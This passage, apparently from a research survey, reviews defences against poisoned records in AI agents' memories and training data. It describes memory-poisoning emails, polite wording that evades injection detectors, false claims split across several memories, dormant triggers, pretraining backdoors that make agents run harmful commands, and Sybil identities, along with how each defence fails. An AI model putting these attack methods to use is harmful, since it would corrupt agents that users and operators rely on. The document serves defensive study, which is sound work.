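- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set. Multiplying by its inverse converts the demonstration's push into an estimate of how far the weights would move. They move less in directions that the other demonstrations constrain tightly.
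- J(π) is the policy's expected return, and ∇J(π) describes how that return changes as the weights change. The superscript T marks the transpose, which lets the formula combine the terms into a single number.

The result is the rate at which the expected return would change if the developer gave the demonstration slightly more weight in training. A positive rate means the demonstration helps. Multiplying the rate by −1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, approximates the change in expected return from deleting the demonstration and retraining.

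The incident table is simple enough that the approximation can be checked by hand. After the attack, it has 67 patch records, 47 of them successes. Estimating the success rate by minimising half the squared error gives H = 1. The formula then gives a change of −(1 − 0.7015) / 67, or −0.00446, in the estimated rate when one false success is deleted. The true change, from 47 of 67 to 46 of 66, is −0.00452.

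The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks, because it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the effect of deleting a record can be extrapolated linearly from the effect of slightly changing its weight. Agia and colleagues also approximate the Hessian to save computation. They cannot calculate J directly, because it depends on how the world responds to the robot, so they run the trained policy several times and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in a run, they estimate which demonstrations made that action more probable. A demonstration gains credit for making actions in successful runs more probable and loses credit for doing so in failed runs.

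Agia and colleagues studied demonstrations that all complete the task, though some make the policy worse. For instance, a demonstrator might rely on a cue that will be absent when the robot works alone. The researchers found that some existing measures of demonstration quality chose data no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. Using less than 33% of the data, selected by influence, they trained policies that matched the state of the art on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark. They report similar gains on physical robots.

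Influence estimates have two weaknesses against a poisoner. They depend on the test runs, so if a backdoor's trigger never appears in those runs, the estimates won't identify the records that planted it. They also score records one at a time. Suppose an attacker added 40 false patch successes, raising the recorded rate to 60 of 80, or 0.75. Deleting any one of them would leave 59 of 79, or 0.747, still above the 0.70 for rolling back, so no single record would seem to affect the decision even though the 40 together changed it.

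### Two screens for an agent's memory

An agent that learns by retrieval can screen records both when it stores them and when it retrieves them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents AM-Sentry, a defence that does both for office assistants that read email and calendar invitations and remember their contents. In the paper's attack, an ordinary-looking message gives the assistant false information, such as a new address for a colleague. Without a defence, the poisoned content entered memory in about 98% of tests and changed the assistant's later behaviour in about 60%.

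AM-Sentry's write screen has three levels of strictness. The lowest simply asks a language model whether a memory will be useful. At the middle level, the model scores the memory from 0 to 1 for origin (o), trustworthiness (r), type (t) and utility (u). A program then calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and admits the memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1, and untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from an untrusted sender has a vulnerability of 0.8 and fails. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1. A false contact from the same sender therefore has a vulnerability of 0.08 and passes this part of the test. One of the attack emails introduces a new colleague and politely asks the assistant to include her in correspondence. The low score for contacts may be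 part of the reason why this level still admitted at least 70% of poisoned memories with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

At the strictest level, a model checks each memory against a seven-item list, including sensitive data, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. The model rejects a memory outright if it judges the memory too likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. With the three more capable models, this level admitted 15% of poisoned memories on average, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77%. The read screen removes retrieved memories that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With both screens, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models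 and 20% with Llama.

Torres and colleagues measured how much screening reduced performance on a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. For one agent, scores for similarity to the reference answers fell by at most about 0.04 with most models. They fell further with Llama because it blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately. The study does not report how many harmless memories the screens rejected.

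They also tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who did not know about it. This matters because a change of tone can defeat a text screen. One detector, which asks a language model to look for planted instructions, caught 85% of their attacks when the wording was commanding but only 6% when it was polite. AM-Sentry coped with the polite versions, but an attacker who could test messages against its checklist might find other wordings that pass.

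### Testing what a lesson does

Chen and colleagues screen lessons by what happens when an agent uses them. In one of their examples, an agent has stored the lesson that routine cleanup means emptying the whole workspace. That might suit one task, but if a user asks the agent to delete temporary files and keep the project, following the lesson would delete the project too.

ExpGuard's training data comes from pairs of runs that start from the same saved task state, just before the agent would read a lesson. One run uses the original lesson, and the other uses a version in which a language model has replaced the advice with neutral text. If an attack succeeds only with the original, the lesson is labeled an attack risk. If the legitimate task succeeds only with the neutral version, the lesson is labeled a task-failure risk. The task-failure label can identify bad advice even when nobody planted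 it.

These paired runs are too slow to repeat whenever an agent needs a lesson, so Chen and colleagues train a smaller model to predict the labels. Its input is a graph connecting the lesson to the current task and to the actions, observations and files behind the lesson. When the agent retrieves a lesson, the predictor estimates both risks. If either reaches a threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson and the predictor checks it again. The system withholds any lesson that is still too risky after a fixed number of rewrites.

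At a 10% false-positive rate, ExpGuard caught 69–76% of risky lessons, 13 to 22 percentage points more than the best alternative in each setting. Roughly 7–16% of all lessons were risky. If 100 of 1,000 lessons were risky, ExpGuard would flag about 72 of them along with 90 harmless ones, so most flagged lessons would be harmless. Rewriting flagged lessons wastes less than deleting them, but it still takes time and may remove good advice.

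Chen and colleagues then tested the full system against three attacks on each of three benchmarks. ExpGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 45–72% to 9–27%, depending on the attack and benchmark. Under the same attacks, the agents completed 60–71% of their legitimate tasks, up from 19–44%. The defence added 9.7 seconds per task on average.

The threshold strongly affected these results. At zero, the system withheld every lesson, so no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 11–13% of their tasks. At 0.99, attacks succeeded 57–69% of the time. The agents completed most tasks at thresholds between 0.076 and 0.093. The best value differed by benchmark, so a developer would need labelled examples from the agent's own work to choose a threshold. ExpGuard checks only lessons that the agent explicitly retrieves, so a memory that enters the prompt another way would need a separate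 check.

### Records that are harmless one at a time

Gao and colleagues compiled 1,227 test cases to study attacks that a screen might miss when it examines each memory alone. The test memories are mostly facts, preferences and instructions rather than full accounts of past attempts, but agents store and retrieve both in much the same way. The simplest cases use a single false memory that is harmful by itself, such as a claim that a company's software has moved to the attacker's address.

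Other cases divide the false claim among several memories. One memory might record that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third its address. Each is plausible, but an agent that retrieves all three may send software to the attacker. A third group of cases uses dormant memories, which affect behaviour only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares the monthly financial report.

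The percentages below show how often the agents followed the poisoned memories, together with their accuracy on ordinary tasks:

| Defence | Single false memory | Claim split across memories | Dormant memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language-model judge before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
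| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check prevented 89% of the corruption from single false memories, but only 56% from split claims and 64% from dormant memories. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot in screening before storage. That seems too strong, since the check still prevented more than half of the corruption from each of these two attacks, though it clearly works best when the harm is visible in one record.

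Preferring reliable sources at retrieval had almost no effect on single false memories, but it stopped about two-thirds of the split attacks, probably because a split attack usually needs every piece and leaving one out can break it. With screening before storage, 39% of the split attacks got past the screen but failed because the agent did not retrieve all the pieces. When it did retrieve them all, 84% of the attacks succeeded. Split attacks would be a hard test for ExpGuard and AM-Sentry, because they assess retrieved items one by one.

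### Starting without clean data

A developer with a new system may have no verified records for training a discriminator or choosing a threshold. *WAPP* (2026) studies this problem in web application firewalls, which block malicious requests to a website. Here the records are past requests, and the policy is a set of rules for what each field on the site may contain. If the firewall learns these rules from live traffic, an attacker can send requests that teach it to accept dangerous characters.

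A small amount of poisoned data was enough to make a learned rule let attacks through. In a login field on a practice website, a rule learned from 990 legitimate requests blocked all ten test attacks. When 0.2% of the training data (about two requests) was poisoned, the rule let through 17% of attacks on average. At 0.5% it let through half, and at 1% all of them. The rule blocked no legitimate requests in the test, so user complaints would not have revealed the problem.

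WAPP's filter uses seven signals that need no verified examples. It can discard requests that the existing firewall flagged, requests that the website did not answer successfully, and requests that arrived in a short burst. It can also cap the number of requests from one IP address. It requires at least 50 requests from at least 50 addresses before it writes a rule. The rule allows a special character in a field only if that character appears in at least 90% of the values seen in that field.

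On a test set with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, these signals together reduced the share of rules that admitted an attack from 73% to 11%. The share of attacks admitted fell from 35% to 9%, and the rules blocked 2.2% of legitimate requests. The 90% requirement contributed more than any other signal. Forty poisoned requests survived the filter, but the requirement limited what they could change. If honest users never type a certain character, an attacker must supply nine values containing it for each honest value. This takes many requests for a busy field but far fewer for one with little honest traffic.

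The requirement also caused most of the false positives. With the default filter, the rules for the login field and a comment field blocked every attack at contamination rates up to 10%. They also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate login names and all 15 legitimate comments, far above the study's 5% limit on false positives. People use many punctuation marks in comments, but few marks appear in 90% of them. A language model given the same trusted data wrote a less restrictive rule for the comment field, which blocked 26% of 50 legitimate comments, compared with 78% for the standard rule, but admitted two of ten attacks that the standard rule blocked.

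WAPP also scores each rule by the amount of evidence behind it, but this score was a poor guide to whether the rule was safe. Developers therefore have to test each rule on known attacks and known legitimate requests before enforcing it. WAPP can filter a log without clean data, but developers still need some to check whether the resulting rules are usable.

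## Removing duplicates and counting independent evidence

Each of the 27 false patch successes in the incident example could pass a quality screen. But the records may describe 27 separate incidents or repeat a single one. If they are copies, removing duplicates almost eliminates the attack, as long as developers can tell copies from honest records that happen to agree.

### How repetition moves a policy

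When training updates a model's parameters, every copy of a record contributes the same gradient, so 21 copies have the same effect as one record with 21 times the weight. The 21 extra patch records that would make the imitator favour patching could therefore all be copies of a single demonstration.

Copies also take up space in an agent's prompt. Suppose an agent retrieves the five records most similar to its task. If the closest match is false and has four copies, the agent retrieves the same false record five times and no accurate ones.

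An agent may also mistake repetition for corroboration, though the evidence on this is mixed. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked four language models 1,900 questions about fictional events, which the models could answer only from the documents supplied. A model with 8 billion parameters answered 72.6% correctly from one document, 72.1% from five copies of it and 71.6% from five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, such as news and blogs, it answered 87.8% correctly.

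Every document in that experiment supported the right answer, whereas a poisoned record usually contradicts honest ones. Ross and colleagues cite two other studies that come closer to this situation. In one, sources disagreed, and copies from a single source swayed models as strongly as real agreement between several sources. In the other, which used controversial claims, paraphrases changed a model's position more readily than the same number of diverse documents.

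### Exact and near copies

Exact hashing is the deduplication method that needs the least compute. A program computes a hash of each record and keeps one record per hash. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training of an open language model, reports that this step alone removed 66% of the documents collected for pretraining.

Exact hashing misses a copy if even one character differs. Hashing a whole signed experience record would miss nearly every copy that an issuer signs anew, because each has its own serial number. Developers therefore have to hash only the fields that describe the event, and even then small edits to those fields cause misses. On 13,197 prompts from real users, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a duplicate rate of 5.81% with exact hashing and 31.32% with a method that also finds near copies.

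That method breaks each record into short overlapping fragments and measures how many fragments two records share. For sets of fragments A and B, the Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of fragments in both sets divided by the number in either. Take the report "patched the login service in place and errors stopped within five minutes". Its 12 words give ten three-word fragments. Changing "five" to "six" alters two of them, so the two versions share eight fragments out of 12, and J is 0.67.

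Comparing every pair this way would take too long for a large log, so developers use MinHash. A program applies a hash function to each of a record's fragments and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two records have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because every fragment in the combined set is equally likely to give the smallest result, and the records match only if both contain that fragment. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each record a short signature.

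In the standard procedure, which *PUFFER* (2026) adapts for datasets that keep growing, the program divides each signature into B bands of R values and treats two records as possible duplicates if they match in at least one whole band. Two records with similarity J have a 1 − (1 − J^R)^B probability of matching this way. With 20 bands of five values, the two versions of the patch report would have a 94% chance of matching, while two records with a similarity of 0.3 would have a 5% chance. The program can then calculate the exact similarity of the matching pairs.

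The developer still has to choose a similarity threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check on post-training tasks that uses seven-character fragments and a threshold of 0.95. At those settings, changing one character in the middle of a record normally alters seven fragments and lowers the similarity below 0.95 unless the record has at least 279 characters. The check could therefore miss a copy of a short incident report with one altered digit. A lower threshold would catch the copy but also merge more honest reports that use the same standard wording.

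### Matching by meaning and matching trajectories

A paraphrase may share almost no fragments with the original. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to verify factual claims, uses MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 and then adds a second pass to find paraphrases. The second pass compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and removes a claim if its cosine similarity to one already kept is 0.70 or more. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.)

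Records with similar embeddings can have different meanings. "Patching fixed the login fault" and "patching did not fix the login fault" may have very close embeddings, although they are opposite evidence. *RARE* (2026) addresses this problem in document retrieval by using embeddings only to find candidate pairs. A language model then judges whether each pair states the same fact.

For trajectories, a developer can use short runs of consecutive steps as the fragments. A trajectory of 50 steps has 48 three-step runs. If someone copies it and changes one action in the middle, three of the runs change, and the similarity is 45/51, or 0.88. Robot data needs rounding first, because sensor readings vary slightly even when a robot repeats the same movement. For the same reason, two long recordings that agree to the last decimal place are almost certainly copies.

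Identical language-model rollouts can be separate attempts. A model may write the same short answer twice in a group of eight, and the GRPO update depends on how often that answer appears. If those are the only two correct answers, each gets an advantage of +1.73, for a total of +3.46. Deleting one would leave one correct answer among seven, with an advantage of +2.45, so training would reinforce that answer less.

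Developers must also decide which copy to keep. *DecomposeRL* keeps the first, while the software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web text, chooses at random by default. If an attacker has copied an honest trajectory and altered one step, random choice may delete the original and keep the altered version. Keeping the earliest entry in the receiver's append-only log would prevent this. *Fine PT-PT Web* also stores a weight for each surviving document that rises with its number of copies, up to a cap. This preserves some information about honest repetition, but an attacker could use copies to raise a false record's weight up to the cap.

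### The key must identify the event

In the incident example, suppose the 27 false successes are copies of one event. Deduplication removes 26 of them, which leaves patching with 21 successes in 41 attempts, a success rate of 0.512. Rolling back still has a success rate of 0.70, so the operator rolls back.

If the developer treats records as duplicates whenever the action and outcome match, rolling back and patching are each left with one success and one failure. Both success rates become 0.50, and the real difference between the actions disappears. The 42 successful rollbacks looked repetitive, but they were separate observations, and collapsing them into one record discards evidence of how often rolling back works.

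*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a similar loss in text that a language model generated about 167,034 patients. Duplicated text made up 51.3% of the tokens in answers about patients' risks, but removing it also "discards genuine repeats", because two patients can have the same risk, just as two services can recover after the same patch.

The deduplication key, meaning the fields that must match, therefore has to identify the event. For incidents, it could combine the service, the start time and an incident number. The number should come from a monitoring system that issuers cannot edit. If issuers supply it, an attacker can invent 27 incident numbers, and patching's rate returns to 0.701. When two issuers report the same event, the table should count it once. If they disagree about the outcome, someone needs to investigate, because keeping whichever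 record arrived first could preserve the false one.

### Poison that does not repeat itself

Attackers can easily avoid exact matching. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted false passages in a database that a language model searches to answer questions. The attack succeeded 90–99% of the time across three sets of questions. Removing passages with identical hashes made no difference, because GPT-4 had written the false text in each passage separately and the hashes differed.

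Later defences look at more than identical text, but they have not solved the problem. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reviews several of them. One reranks the retrieved passages to push planted text down the list, but an attacker who edits about 1% of the characters can regain most of the attack's lost success rate. Another labels passages by the credibility of their source, which reduced one attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one document, which cites several supposedly independent authorities, so there are no duplicates to remove.

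An attacker may need surprisingly little varied text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. They planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. It took hold with 250 poisoned documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

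Souly and colleagues did not test deduplication, but it would probably have done little. Each poisoned document combined the opening of an ordinary text, usually a few hundred characters, with the trigger and 400–900 random tokens, so any two would share little besides the trigger. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' findings for RLVR.

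The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a harmful command and tested whether the backdoor survived clean post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 200 times as much poison, it worked on 20%. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest the number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour.

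It is also unclear how model size affects what survives. Hu and colleagues found that their attack became more successful as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text that favoured one name over another and found that larger models retained proportionally less of the effect after instruction tuning. The two studies planted very different behaviours, so neither result settles the question for experience records.

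Ordinary data curation does not reliably separate such material from clean text either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared published sets of poisoned text with their clean counterparts and found that the proportions surviving curation differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

### One party with many identities

If duplicates are worded too differently for content matching to catch, a developer can count issuers instead, for example by requiring successes from five issuers before trusting a new procedure. But one person may control all five. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, named this problem and argued that it has no practical solution without a trusted authority that ties identities to real parties.

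He argues that if a receiver tries to tell strangers apart by testing each identity directly, the only convincing test is a task that one party could not complete for two identities at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the receiver tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass as any number.

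The receiver could instead accept newcomers when existing members vouch for them. If it requires q members to vouch, q dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. In the incident example, if any two of the ten issuers could approve a new one, an attacker with two stolen keys could create 27 issuers and have each submit one false success. Raising q helps only if q exceeds the number of dishonest members. Honest members must also test newcomers at the same time, because otherwise an attacker can satisfy one group of members and then reuse the same resources to satisfy another.

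Douceur concludes that these conditions are unrealistic in a large distributed system. *WAPP*'s requirement for requests from 50 addresses has the same weakness, since one attacker can control that many. A trusted authority can do better, but only if it gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive.

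### One submission per credential

Once an authority has registered the participants, software can limit what each one submits. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) does this for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates. It also keeps participants anonymous, so the receivers cannot just look for repeated names.

The authority allows each account one active credential, which contains a secret number u. In every training round, the software hashes the round's public details to obtain a base value g, and the participant computes a pseudonym

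N = g^u

A cryptographic proof shows that the pseudonym N comes from a valid credential without revealing u. If someone uses a credential twice in a round, both submissions have the same pseudonym. The base value changes each round, so the pseudonym does too, and nobody can use it to follow an honest participant from round to round.

Two servers group submissions by pseudonym. If two different submissions share a pseudonym, the servers exclude both. If an identical message is sent again, they ignore the repeat. They do not compare the content of updates, so rewording or adding noise does not help the attacker. Creating a submission took a median of 2.11 milliseconds and checking it took 3.01, not counting the separate test of the update's size.

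Mishra and colleagues leave three threats out of scope: false registrations, people who share credentials, and harmful updates within the size limit. An attacker who registers 27 accounts can therefore still make 27 submissions. Excluding every update from a credential used more than once in a round also allows sabotage, because a thief can use a stolen credential to cancel its owner's honest update.

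One submission per round would be too strict for incident records, since an honest issuer may see several incidents in a day. A rate limit is more flexible. If each issuer could add at most three patch records a week, an attacker with one stolen key would need nine weeks to add 27 false successes, giving developers that long to notice. An attacker with nine keys could still do it in one week. The limit would also delay honest records after a major failure, when they may be most useful. Developers can set a lower limit for new issuers or combine rate limits with per-issuer weights.

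### Endorsements and observations

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) lets each identity endorse an entry only once in a memory that many agents share. When enough identities have endorsed an entry for use with a particular tool, other agents can use it with that tool without checking it again. A valid rejection stops this process and sends the entry to a panel of up to 31 later users, where 20 acceptances clear it and 12 rejections remove it.

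Suppose an entry needs N endorsements and the attacker controls f identities. At least N − f honest reviewers must then miss the problem. If each has at least a probability q of catching it, the chance that a poisoned entry gets through without a dispute is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f)

If an entry needs ten endorsements and four come from hostile identities, six honest reviewers must also miss the problem. If each has a 60% chance of catching it, the limit is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. With ten hostile identities, no honest endorsement is needed and the limit is 100%, so the guarantee depends on keeping Sybil identities out. Jiang and colleagues add a second term for entries that a panel wrongly clears, and in their main simulated setting the total was 0.896% per attempt. None of their simulated attacks exceeded the bound.

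Reviewers also have to make different mistakes from one another. Jiang and colleagues found that correlated errors raised the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from diverse models and users. Yet each of their live tests, with up to 90 agents, used a single model family to write, check and review the entries. None of the 12 planted entries gained enough endorsements. This is encouraging, but even if the 12 attempts were independent, they would all fail about one time in 20 if the true success rate were 22%.

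If ten reviewers find a report of a successful patch plausible, the incident table should still count one event, because the reviewers endorsed the report without observing further patches. If the table counted endorsements as outcomes, 27 endorsements of a single false success would be enough to make the operator patch. Two issuers may not be independent observers either. Both may have copied the same monitoring alert, or an attacker may have had one false record rewritten several times to look like corroboration. Developers therefore need to know how each issuer learned of the event before they treat agreement as additional evidence.

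## Limiting the influence of each record and issuer

An influence cap limits the damage from bad records by restricting how far one record, issuer or group of records can move the policy. It applies to honest and dishonest records alike, so developers don't have to identify the bad ones first. This is useful because they often cannot tell whether an unusual record is false, or whether two issuers learned of an event independently. Where to apply the cap depends on the learner. In a table of success rates, developers can limit the weight of each issuer's records. In gradient training, they can limit how much each record changes the model. For an agent that reads its records, they can limit how much of the prompt untrusted records fill.

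### One average per issuer

In the incident example, 27 false successes made the operator patch because the table counted records. Suppose the developers instead calculate each issuer's own success rate and average those rates with equal weight. Each honest issuer recorded two successes in four patches, so patching still has a rate of 0.50. Rolling back stays at 0.70 if every issuer supplied the same number of those records. A false issuer that reports only successful patches raises patching's rate to

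(10 × 0.5 + 1) / 11 = 0.545

whether it submits 27 records or 27,000, and the operator keeps rolling back.

An attacker with enough identities can still flip the choice to patching. Six false issuers raise patching's rate to 11/16, or 0.688, which is not enough, but seven raise it to 12/17, or 0.706, which is. If the false issuers also report that every rollback failed, three are enough, because patching then has a rate of 0.615 and rolling back 0.538. The cap's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. Requiring an in-person check for each identity makes seven hard to get, while requiring only an email address barely slows an attacker.

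Equal averages also give a newcomer with one record as much weight as an issuer with hundreds. Developers can avoid this by letting an issuer's weight grow with its number of records n up to a limit c:

w = min(n, c)

With c = 4, the false issuer's 27 records still raise patching's rate to only 0.545, while a newcomer's single success raises it to 0.512.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested how a few extra identities help an attacker in federated learning, where participants are called clients. Ten honest clients each held images of a different handwritten digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. The model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one false client and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The false clients were just two of the twelve, but only one honest client had any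 1s. A cap on each issuer's share of the whole log can still let a false issuer control what the policy learns about a type of incident that few others have seen.

### Contributors that resemble each other

If developers cannot make false identities hard to create, they can try to give a group of them less weight. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to do this, on the assumption that identities working towards the same false result will send more similar updates than honest clients do. The server adds up each client's updates during training and measures the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. A client's weight is roughly one minus its highest similarity to any other client, so a highest similarity of 0.95 gives a weight of about 0.05.

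That weight would still be too high for a large group, since 990 false clients at 0.05 each would count as much as about 50 honest ones. FoolsGold therefore stretches the scale so that very similar clients get a weight of zero. It also reduces the penalty for an honest client that happens to resemble a more suspicious one. In a test with 990 false clients and ten honest ones, FoolsGold prevented the attack, but the attack succeeded without the stretching step.

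FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, because it has no similar updates from accomplices to detect. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with a method that removes outliers. They also tested attackers who knew how it worked. Two false clients could add random noise to one update and subtract the same noise from the other, which made the updates look different without changing their sum. FoolsGold countered this by comparing only the parameters that most affected the model's output. Another attacker sent poisoned updates only when its clients' histories looked sufficiently different. A large enough group can still succeed this way, but in one setting it took at least ten false clients for each honest opponent, whereas an attack on ordinary federated learning needs only slightly more false clients than honest opponents.

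The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of clients, a limitation that *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) emphasises. With 10,000 clients, the server would have to compare about 50 million pairs.

A more basic difficulty with experience records is that honest issuers often agree. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold still worked when honest clients had similar mixtures of images, because random sampling made their updates differ. In the incident table, however, all ten honest issuers report the same result, two successes in four patches, so a similarity rule applied to their success rates would flag them first. Developers would need to compare something more detailed, such as the gradients or the full sequence of steps.

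### Clipping each record's gradient

When training updates a neural network, developers can limit the gradient from each record. If g is that gradient and ‖g‖ is its length, clipping replaces it with

g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

where C is the maximum length. A shorter gradient stays the same, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. In ordinary gradient descent, training averages the gradients of a batch of B records and multiplies the result by a learning rate η. One record can therefore move the weights by at most ηC/B in a step. Many training programs clip only the combined gradient of the batch, which keeps training stable but does not limit one record's share of it.

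The bound covers a single step. With C = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 100, it is 0.001. A record used in 50 steps can contribute up to 0.05, and 27 such records that all push in the same direction can contribute up to 1.35. Longer training raises these totals. The totals also leave out indirect effects, because after a false record changes the weights, every later gradient depends on the changed weights.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested a training method from differential privacy that clips each gradient and can also add random noise. They used models that classify images and customer purchases, and found that poisoned examples tended to produce larger gradients than clean ones.

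Clipping hindered but did not stop an attack that used crafted examples to make a simple model of customer purchases misclassify a chosen item. With a single example, the attack succeeded 46.58% of the time without clipping and 9.33% with tight clipping. When the attacker could add several examples, the success rate stayed above 94.67% at every clipping level, although tightening the limit from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number of examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Equal averages in the incident table have a similar weakness, but the attacker needs more identities because extra records from the same issuer do not help.

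Adding enough noise lowered the success rate of the attack with several examples to 7.14%, but the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy. Clipping helped against randomly flipped labels, cutting the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1% at the highest level of poisoning. Against a stronger attack on general accuracy, clipping either didn't help or increased the damage. With the clipping limit at 2.0, the loss was 21.7%, compared with 17.8% without clipping. Hong and colleagues studied classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to policies, but small updates in the same direction add up in any model that learns from gradients.

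### Trust in the ranking of an agent's memories

When an agent learns by retrieval, a record has no direct effect until it enters the prompt. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) studied whether trust in a memory's source could be used to control which memories enter the prompt. The study ran Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about facts scattered through a long chat history. The agent answered each question from 15 retrieved memories.

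The attack was deliberately simple. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a false answer and three short exchanges that stated it in wording close to the question's. One false answer was that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store but 20% of the retrieved context, or three of the 15 places, and a false memory ranked first for every question. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300 as a result of the attack.

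Aegis screens memories before storing them, but it refused none of the 360. With its language-model stage, the same screen caught 83.2% of attacks in a test of commands hidden in content that an agent reads. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words. (The abstract gives 1.5%, which is the figure for the version without the language model.) Karunanidhi argues that no screen can generally recognise a plain falsehood from its text alone. This is convincing for a memory examined in isolation, but the true answers were in the same store, so a consistency check like the one Gao and colleagues tested might have flagged many of the false ones.

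Aegis also ranks retrieved memories by a score that includes trust:

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust + other terms

Here wₛ and wₜ are the weights on similarity and trust. Memories from untrusted channels, such as web pages, have a trust value of 0, and the user's own conversations, which Aegis calls internal, have 0.7. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory with similarity u outranks an internal one with similarity v when

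wₛ · u > wₛ · v + 0.7 · wₜ

Rearranging this shows that the untrusted memory needs a similarity lead, u − v, of more than 0.7 · wₜ / wₛ. With the weights that Aegis shipped with, the required lead was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.175. Because the attack copied the questions' wording, the false memories had a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence and passed easily. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight:

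| Ranking of the poisoned memory | Similarity lead needed | False memories in the context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust term | 0 | 20.0% | 0.300 |
| wₜ = 0.15, wₛ = 0.60 (as shipped) | 0.175 | 20.0% | 0.317 |
| wₜ = 0.35, wₛ = 0.45 | 0.544 | 8.8% | 0.475 |

The difference between the first two accuracy figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The higher weight clearly helped, but every untrusted memory in this test was false, so Karunanidhi built two more versions of the store.

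One version had the same poison but also marked harmless memories, 18.7% of the store, as untrusted. The higher weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. None of those harmless memories contained answers, so excluding them also removed distractions, and Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper bound. The other version had no poison and marked the genuine answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without the trust term to 0.042 with it, and the agent retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. It usually admitted that it did not know. An attacker could cause this failure by getting true information to arrive through an untrusted channel, and an overcautious developer could cause it by accident.

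The higher weight thus excluded all the true untrusted answers, yet in the first test it let false memories fill more than one place in 15. This is probably because the attacker wrote memories to resemble the questions, whereas honest sources do not. Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work for this kind of score, but the study tried only two values, which is too few to support that conclusion. A required lead between 0.32 and 0.544 might have blocked this poison and admitted some honest evidence. However, the attacker did not try to optimise the wording, and one who did might have achieved a larger lead.

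### A quota for untrusted records

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust weight with a quota that would cap the share of the context untrusted memories can occupy, whatever their scores. Trusted memories would stay in the context even if the attacker's text were almost identical to the question, and an untrusted memory could still be included when it contained the only answer. Karunanidhi did not build or test the quota.

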